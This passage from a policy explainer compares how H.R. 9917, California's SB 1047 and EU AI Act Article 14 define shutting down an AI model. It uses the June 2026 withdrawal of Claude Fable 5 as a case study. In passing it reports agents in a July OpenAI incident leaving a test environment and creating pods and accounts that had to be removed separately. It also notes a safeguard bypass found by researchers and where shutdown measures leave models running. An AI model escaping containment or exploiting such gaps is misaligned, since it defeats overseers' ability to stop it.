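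The bill defines "red-teaming" and "loss-of-control scenario" but not "shut down". Shutting down presumably means more than stopping inference and ending access, because the bill lists those separately and courts tend to avoid readings that make part of a law redundant. The bill also makes suspending and shutting down separate steps in a graduated response, which suggests a shutdown lasts longer. It could mean unloading the weights from chip memory, cancelling queued jobs or halting further training. A company could choose the easiest of these and report that it had complied.

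Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. Its binding rules would be due within 90 days, so companies could have to build the ability to shut down a model three months before they get any guidance on what that involves. An individual order could be more precise and specify which queues to empty or which credentials to revoke, but a company that had prepared only for the four listed actions might not be able to obey it quickly.

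The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a similar measure, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move. The Senate then blocked Kennedy's bill, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Giella also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill focused on agents. It would have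 NIST, the US standards institute, develop ways to track agents and to let people grant and revoke the agents' access. That comes closer than H.R. 9917 to dealing with what agents do in other companies' systems.

### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, did define its term. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. A "full shutdown" meant that all of the following ceased to operate:

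- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model that a developer controlled;
- all derivatives of the model that a developer controlled.

Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with limited further training and copies combined with other software. Because the definition covered training and derivatives, it was more complete than anything in H.R. 9917. Under such a definition, a developer would need a list of every version it held, and in July OpenAI turned out not to have one.

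The developer had to have the shutdown capability before it began training the model, and had to write down the conditions for using it. It also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model.

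### A halt in a safe state

The EU's rule is law but does not yet apply. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or sorts emergency calls. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

Article 14 does not define a safe state, and the right one depends on the system. Software that ranks job applicants can stop halfway through a list because the remaining applications can wait. But if software that sorts emergency calls stops, the calls have to go straight to human dispatchers. A button that only made the software reject calls would stop it without leaving it in a safe state. H.R. 9917 and SB 1047 describe actions to take, whereas Article 14 also describes the condition that should result, though only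 "as appropriate and proportionate".

The button stops one system but not the model it is built on. Suppose 50 emergency services use call-sorting software built on the same model. If a supervisor in Lyon presses the button, the software stops there but keeps running at the other 49 services.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies Article 14 of the AI Act from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also moved machinery to a list of products that mainly follow their own sector's rules, so the Machinery Regulation will still be the main law governing the stop control on an AI-controlled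 press.

### What each text leaves running

| Meaning of "stopped" | H.R. 9917 | SB 1047 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No inference runs | Listed, for the company's own service | Yes, for all copies the developer controls | Within one system |
| 2. No user can reach it | Listed | Yes, at the developer, except for cached answers | Within one system |
| 3. No job waits to run | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | If a safe state requires it |
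| 4. No agent's effects continue | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | If a safe state requires it |
| 5. No usable weights remain | Ruled out after an order | Not required | Not required |

H.R. 9917 rules out the fifth meaning by requiring a company that receives an order to preserve the weights. Investigators can then study the model, as OpenAI's investigators could in July. The rule also protects the company, which would gain little from a successful appeal if it had already destroyed the model. The company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

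The bill doesn't specify how the company should preserve the weights. A single encrypted copy on a disconnected drive would meet the requirement, and so would leaving the weights on every server. Restarting from the drive would take deliberate work by several people, whereas changing one setting could bring the replicas on the servers back within minutes.

The audit could miss queued jobs and the effects of agents' actions. An inspector could test the gateways, check the company's inference records, find no activity and confirm that the company had obeyed, even though a program that an agent had started on a rented server was still running. The inspector would have no reason to look for that program unless the order had mentioned it.

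### Copies that belong to somebody else

An order to a developer covers only the copies that the developer controls. SB 1047 included this limit in its definition of a full shutdown, which did not cover published weights that someone else had downloaded and was running independently.

H.R. 9917 applies only to a company that offers a covered model to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If 40 unrelated hosting companies each earned $50 million a year from the same downloadable model, they would take in $2 billion together, but the department could not order any of them to stop. The bill also exempts anyone who runs or offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The department would update these definitions every year and would have to consider how developers release their weights, so it could narrow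 this gap. It would still have to find the copies, some of which would be abroad.

Lieu instead bases his case for the bill on unauthorised hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers do not publish the weights (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). An order can reach every copy of such a model as long as nobody has stolen one and every company hosting it cooperates.

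Article 14 applies to the AI system rather than to the original model's developer, so a firm that builds a recruitment tool on a downloaded model and sells it in the EU has to provide a way to stop the tool. The rule covers some copies of the model that an order to the original developer would miss, but only one product at a time.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that less capable models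 could do the same.

On Friday 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute and recorded the result. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the end of the log. In Eastern time, the sequence was:

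| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 9:01 pm | Anthropic has announced the withdrawal, but Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:57:55 pm | Willison's 36th test call goes out and succeeds four seconds later |
| 9:58:59 pm | The 37th goes out and fails one second later |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
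| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms |

### Refusal at a gateway

In a typical service, an operator can refuse access to one model like this:

1. Every request names a model and carries a key that identifies the customer's account.
2. The gateway looks up the model's name in a table that shows which replicas serve it.
3. The operator removes or blocks that entry.
4. The gateway answers any further request for the model with an error and passes nothing on to a replica.

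A large service has many gateway servers, each with its own copy of the table. If each server fetches a new copy every 60 seconds, at evenly spread times, half of them will still admit requests 30 seconds after the change. Requests already admitted can also run to the end.

Willison's log fits this kind of refusal. The last two successful calls took four or five seconds, but the failed one took one second, probably because no replica had to load the prompt and write an answer. The error code was 404, the web's standard code for something a server cannot find, and the message included a recommendation to use another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Replicas that had lost power could not have produced that message, so it came from a working server that had instructions to refuse the call.

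The log gives the time of refusal to within 61 seconds, but only for one customer. Other customers may have lost access a little earlier or later.

A gateway can also be too coarse to carry out an order exactly, because it can sort requests only by information it has, such as the account or the model's name. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans whom the directive did not cover. In the terms of the machinery standards, the government asked for a narrower span of control than the stop device could provide, so the company had to use a wider one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow weakness.

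### What the June order did not stop

The withdrawal stopped the models in the second sense for the public, at least for new requests. It did not require Anthropic to switch off any chips, and all the company's other models stayed available. Anthropic also kept the weights, since it put the same models back into service less than three weeks later.

Inference probably continued as well. The directive did not bar Anthropic's American employees from the models. During the suspension, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and found that it stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. US government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. This work probably required running the model.

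From 26 to 30 June, some American organisations could use the underlying model as Mythos 5, while the gateways still refused it to everyone as Fable 5. A circuit breaker could not have kept the model available to those organisations while blocking everyone else, because both names referred to the same weights and access depended on the table of names and accounts.

A customer's agent using Fable 5 at 9:58 pm would have lost access to the model at its next call, but software designed to switch models after an error could have continued the task with Opus 4.8.

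Customers could also reach the two models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. On 12 June, Anthropic promised to remove access for all users but gave no separate times for these resellers. The resellers' customers got Fable 5 back shortly after Anthropic's own customers did, because each cloud service had to re-enable it. At least four organisations therefore each controlled a way to reach the models.

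A model offered through several gateways stays available until the last one closes. If Anthropic closes its own gateway at 9:59 pm and a reseller closes its gateway at 11:30 pm, users can reach the model through the reseller for another hour and a half. H.R. 9917 could help because it applies to companies that operate a covered model for others, whether or not they developed it. A cloud company with enough revenue from the model could therefore receive its own order.

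### Four hours and 38 minutes

Willison's first failed call came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. This interval is not comparable with the 3 seconds the cutting disc needs to stop, because it starts when Anthropic received the letter, whereas the disc's time starts after someone has decided to press the button.

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. By 9:01 pm, at most 3 hours and 40 minutes after it arrived, Anthropic's staff had worked out whom it covered, established that they could not separate foreign users from American ones, decided to cut off everyone and written an announcement. Willison's access lasted almost another hour. Anthropic may have spent some of that time changing the gateways and some warning customers or coordinating with the cloud companies. The public record does not separate the technical work from the rest, so these times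 do not show how fast Anthropic could cut off access in an emergency.

The full interval still matters to anyone waiting for the model to stop, because an agent that acts once a second can take 16,680 actions in 4 hours and 38 minutes.

H.R. 9917 would add steps before the letter. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and the department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would then have to act "as soon as practicable". SB 1047 asked for a shutdown capability that worked "promptly", and Article 14 sets no time at all. An engineer can test a press against a stopping time measured in seconds, but an auditor would have no specific time limit for shutting down a model to check a company against.

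### Whether the bill fits the incidents behind it

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. It presents the bill as a response to both that case and OpenAI's July incident, but the bill's text does not fit either one very well.

The emergency power requires a covered incident, such as sabotage of a shutdown, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. In June, Amazon researchers had found a prompt that got past a safeguard. The government could have argued that the model had acted against its developer's instructions, which can count as a loss of control. But the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, which may well be what the researchers were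 doing.

It is also unclear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately or to a company's combined revenue from all its covered models. If it applies to each model separately, Fable 5 could not have qualified in June 2026, because it had earned nothing in 2025. The power would then not cover the newest models for at least their first months on the market. Counting combined revenue would avoid this problem.

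As Broadband Breakfast points out, the July incident began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The sponsors could answer that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and that a model already on sale was also involved. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

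### Disagreement over the off switch

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks some participants in the debate know little about the technology. In an interview that Giella quotes, he said that AI systems cannot yet take over computers by themselves and become impossible to shut down. He would rather require monitoring. The June withdrawal supports part of this view, since Anthropic took a widely used model out of public reach in one evening without any kill switch law. It is weaker evidence about agents, some of which had created pods and accounts in July that OpenAI had to find and remove separately.

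TechTarget makes nearly the opposite objection, that developers might find a kill switch hard to implement. Both objections can be right, because refusing requests at a gateway is easy but finding everything an agent has started is difficult. If a bill does not define "shut down", critics can object to either meaning.

Supporters of the bill reply that a company able to shut down its models today may not be able to in the future. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no law ensures that the largest developers can shut a system down. This is a reasonable argument for requiring companies to maintain that ability. However, the bill does not expressly require companies to rehearse a shutdown, whereas the British amendment called for regular drills. The American audit comes after an order, so a company might first discover a fault in its shutdown procedure during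 an emergency. The department could reduce that risk by using its powers to investigate beforehand.

Supporters also have different devices in mind. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "reliable off switch", while Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to a car's brakes. The graduated measures that the bill asks the department to consider, which include slowing inference, disabling a capability and moving users to an earlier version of the model, are closer to brakes. Cutting a service from a million requests an hour to 100,000 could limit a wave of fraud while staff investigate, but it would be a poor response to a model that could do serious damage with one request. Moving users to an earlier model is more useful where people depend on the service, because it stops the new model while keeping the service available.

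### A single point of refusal

The June withdrawal is the best evidence that a served model can be stopped at a single point. A model's replicas may run in a dozen buildings, but nobody has to find them if every request passes through one company's gateway. Failover doesn't keep the model available, because the gateway refuses each request before a load balancer can send it anywhere. If resellers also offer the model, access has to be stopped at several points, but the developer can list them from its contracts.

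An operator can also use the gateway to keep a model from spreading. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A gateway can enforce such a limit by accepting requests only from approved accounts.

This kind of stop resembles safe torque off, since the replicas keep their power and weights but no customer can use them. It blocks only requests that pass through the gateway. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights can set up another gateway or do without one, and an operator's own scheduled jobs and internal agents may never use the public gateway. The research model behind most of the July incident had no customers, so closing OpenAI's public gateway would not have stopped any of its agents.
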